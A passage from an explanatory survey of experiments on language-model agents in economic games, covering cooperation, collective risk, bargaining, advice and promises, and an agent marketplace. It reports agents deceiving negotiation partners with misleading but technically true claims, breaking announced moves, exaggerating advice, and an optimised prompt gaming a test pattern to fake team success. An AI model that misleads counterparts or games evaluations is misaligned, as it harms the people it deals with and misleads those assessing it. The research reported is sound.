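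But "cooperate, then defect in the last round" is also standard textbook advice, which a model could follow without calculating anything. Gemini's written reasoning mentioned trust and reputation until round nine and defection in round ten, but textbooks use those words too. To test whether a model is calculating or repeating learned advice, an experiment would have to vary the number of rounds and the chance of meeting a reciprocator, as Andreoni and Miller did with people. Affonso kept these games at ten rounds, and the nine most capable models played each scripted opponent only once per game.

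### When models are told to maximise their own points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared arrangements that might lead six models to cooperate despite selfish instructions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game.

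In single rounds, every model except the old GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in Affonso's tests. Repetition can explain much of the difference, because models given the same selfish instructions cooperated often when the games were repeated.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0 per cent if everyone defects to 100 per cent if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more.

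| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **New partners, with their own recent record shown** | 32% | not tested |
| **New partners, with their earlier partners' records shown too** | 23% | not tested |
| **A mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **A contract** | 80% | 100% |

A *mediator* moves on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then gets 2 if the other player also delegates, 1 if the other defects, and 3 if the other cooperates without delegating. No other choice gets more in any of these cases.

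A *contract* adds payments between the players. If a player who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5, the defector gets 1.5 instead of 3 and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, though the equilibrium is the weaker Nash kind when players see only a partner's own record. All of them also allow everyone to defect. In the experiment, mediators and contracts did best when the models were mixed, but both need someone to enforce them.

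The models handled reputation worst. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with someone who had just cooperated than with someone who had no record, the reverse of Sugden's Humean rule. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable. In repeated play with one partner, changing the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is not a failing, because both probabilities are above the threshold of one half.

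### A fair share at every level of risk

Models may also cooperate when they have nothing to gain. In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues reported 3,950 collective-risk games, in which six players, each with 40 units, try to raise a total of 120 to avert a disaster. They tested five models, first in groups of six copies of the same model, at eleven levels of risk from zero to certainty.

| Model | Given per player at zero risk | The same, when told that only its own cash matters | Games that reached the target | Average kept (best possible: 25.5) |
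|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok gave about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every risk above zero. The students in the original experiment responded much more to the level of risk.

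A player who hates gambling might pay 20 units to remove even a small risk, so the models' flat contributions across risk levels above zero don't prove that they ignored the stakes. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk of disaster, which is harder to defend because it helped nobody. The original prompt never stated a goal, and it told players that the group "must" reach the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the loaded wording with neutral terms, most models still gave at zero risk. Three of the four stopped or gave far less only when the prompt also stated that nothing but their own payoff mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less at 10 per cent risk (7.7 units) than at 90 per cent (20.1).

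In separate questions, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which plan would earn more at each level of risk, but they still contributed the same amount regardless of the risk. Ignorance of the payoffs therefore doesn't explain their behavior.

Testing models with copies of themselves also hid weaknesses. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but when one Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually gave its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and a group that aims for exactly 120 falls short if one contribution is missing.

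The models made other errors when their partners followed fixed rules. With five partners who always gave nothing, Qwen and Grok each gave another 11 or 12 units after the target had become impossible to reach. The prompt didn't show the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain some of this waste.

Mixed groups also complicate the hopeful result in the last column of the *CoopEval* table. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents who copied higher earners, the model that gave the least became more common, because within any group, agents that give less keep more. At 90 per cent risk, success fell to 47 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random. In a population of thirty, the fair-sharing Gemini model won instead at moderate and high risk.

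### Knowing what pays and doing something else

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested the gap between understanding payoffs and acting on them. An agent can collect a safe reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to discover a hidden danger in a partner's task. In the controlled version, a scripted partner always acts correctly on the warning, and the team then earns a bonus worth 1 in total. If the agent's share of the bonus is *α* and the fee is *k*, checking pays when

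*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should check when its share of the bonus is above 45 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly, never checking when its share was just below the threshold and always checking when it was just above.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly, but Opus still checked in 46 per cent of the cases where checking lowered its own payoff, and Fable in 98 per cent. They sometimes wrote that checking would lower their payoff but that keeping the partner from an unsafe choice mattered more. In Harsanyi's terms, they behaved like players of a type whose payoffs include the partner's safety.

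Fable behaved differently when both agents were language models and had to check, pass on warnings and act on them without a script. It checked only 56 per cent of the time when checking was free and 6 per cent when the fee was 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. A type inferred from one version of the game would have badly mispredicted Fable's behaviour in the other. One possible explanation for the difference is that Fable helps when it can be sure the help will work.

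### Partners who think alike

Two agents may run on the same model, which gives them a reason to cooperate that two strangers lack. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine models how similar their decisions in a single-round prisoner's dilemma were to their partner's, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

For an ordinary type in a Bayesian game, this information is worthless, because she defects whatever she expects the other to do. It matters only if she treats her own choice as evidence about the other's. Suppose both players intend to cooperate, and a player who considers defecting thinks the other will do the same with probability *b*. With the standard payoffs, she expects

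*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*

from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so she cooperates if *b* is at least one half. This is the same threshold as for Alger and Weibull's degree of morality, although these players may care only about themselves. The objection that such reasoning is magical thinking has less force when both choices really do come from the same program.

Six of the nine models always defected at a score of zero and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80. They reasoned mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the common good. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always defected and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 but never at 100, where the argument for cooperating is strongest.

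Models were also too easily persuaded to cooperate. Several cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku responded to scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's written reasoning, they nearly always found a close match. An agent that cooperates with anything that seems to think as it does is easy to exploit, because others can imitate its reasoning. Gauthier's constrained maximisers have the same weakness. Each result is based on ten samples per decision.

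### Bargaining against someone who knows your limit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had pairs of agents haggle over ten cheap goods, such as a bag of rice. Each round, both agents named a price and sent a message, for up to six rounds. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint between the two. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each playing against a copy of itself in 80 games per condition.

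Language-model agents bargaining over rice reached a deal at least 97 per cent of the time, even when neither side knew the other's limit. This doesn't conflict with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the seller's and buyer's possible values never overlapped. The rice was worth between $1.20 and $2.10 to the seller and between $2.10 and $3.00 to the buyer, so trade always benefited both. The experiment therefore tests how agents divide a gain, and can't show whether bluffing would make them miss worthwhile deals when a gain is uncertain.

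When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side took 58 to 70 per cent of the gain. Because uninformed agents didn't know the limit, they usually opened with a demand beyond it. Informed agents opened more gently and conceded more than they did when both sides knew everything. An informed agent could probably have earned about half by bargaining as if it knew nothing. Ignorance worked like an unintentional commitment to a tough position.

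The informed agents also misled their partners, which gained them little. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on the five-point honesty scale described earlier, close to "misleading but technically true". In one exchange, a seller whose limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards only for profit made it a tougher but less honest negotiator. Training it as the buyer lowered the price by 45 per cent of the available gain and the model's honesty score by 0.35. Training it as the seller lowered that score by up to 0.72. In one case, the average price rose above what the goods were worth to the untrained buyer, so that buyer lost money by trading. When one model trained in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than before, so the two sides together earned less.

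### Advice and promises

Models that advise someone with different interests reveal much more than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the adviser wanted the listener's action to be 0.12 higher than was best for the listener, equilibrium advice would reveal only which of two ranges the true value was in. The models' messages carried about 4.5 times as much information, because the models exaggerated predictably. Telling them to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

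The adviser's exaggeration is honest only in a limited sense. The listener in the study was a statistical program that corrected for it, but a person who believed the figure would do exactly what the adviser wanted. Some models could also be vague on request. When the prompt stated how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models correctly named one of those ranges in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages.

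In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents make the moves they announce. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played six single-round games in which every player announced a move before playing. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates from 29 per cent for a small Qwen model to 68 per cent for Gemini.

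Some departures from an announced action harm nobody, so the overall rate of departure is not a rate of betrayal. In the volunteer's dilemma, for instance, a player who has said she will help can hold back without harming anyone if somebody else helps. When models could gain by departing from what they had announced, they did so 73 per cent of the time if it did the group no harm and 38 per cent of the time if the gain came at the group's expense.

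The models had also made no promises. The researchers assigned the announcements, told each model that it had made one, and instructed it to maximise its payout. A player who follows that instruction in a game played only once has to act like Hobbes's Foole. The result shows that an announcement alone doesn't restrain these models much, but not how they would treat a commitment they had made themselves.

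### Prompts, shortcuts and judges

Small changes in wording can determine whether a model appears selfish or cooperative. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. With two identical bidders, the Nash equilibrium is for each to bid 0.5, for a profit of 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but makes a profit of 0.9.

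The agents settled at the equilibrium when they were told to consider only the current round. They reached the cooperative outcome when they were told that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised to signal with a low bid and punish anyone who took advantage. Those instructions contain most of the theory of repeated games, so this result shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy but doesn't show that it would think of one without such instructions.

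Another problem is that models may already know the games from their training text. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but kept the well-known payoffs from Axelrod's tournament (5, 3, 1 and 0) in the main version of the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that one reason may be that it appears often in training text. Huynh and colleagues named the game in their original prompt.

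An agent can also succeed by exploiting a pattern in the test. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompt for the model Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but the agents almost stopped checking for hidden dangers. The most attractive option in this test was always the dangerous one, so the agents could avoid it without help. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent. The original success rate alone would have wrongly suggested that the agents had learned to help each other.

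Scoring errors can be just as misleading. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' first program read the message "Interval 7" as the number 7, so it recorded one of the most precise senders as almost uninformative. They found the mistake by reading the messages.

Several studies use one language model to judge another's words. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested, and compared its ratings with those of another developer's model. The two judges ranked the experiments almost identically but differed on what counts as an outright lie, so the comparisons are more reliable than the scores. For the human check, one of the researchers rated twenty games. Shi and colleagues' judge found that most models seldom mentioned breaking an announcement, but the models had been told to give only brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence that they hadn't noticed.

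### Agents that trade real goods

Published observations of language-model agents trading on people's behalf are still rare. The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which describes a market where Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings through the company's messaging system. Once trading began, the agents didn't consult the employees, even to approve a sale. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and exchanged the goods according to the results of one.

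According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* (April 2026), 69 employees took part with $100 each, and their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and some would have paid for such a service.

This shows that agents can complete ordinary trades without supervision. It is weaker evidence about trust between strangers, because the owners were colleagues, the sums were small, and every agent was a version of Claude. The trades also involved a kind of private information that the laboratory games leave out. In those games, researchers give each agent its payoffs as numbers, but here Claude first had to interview the owners about what they would sell, what they hoped to pay and how they wanted their agent to bargain. An agent might therefore bargain well for something its owner didn't quite want.

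The owners' satisfaction also doesn't show that they got good prices. A seller whose agent accepted $20 may be pleased with the sale and never learn that the buyer would have paid $30.
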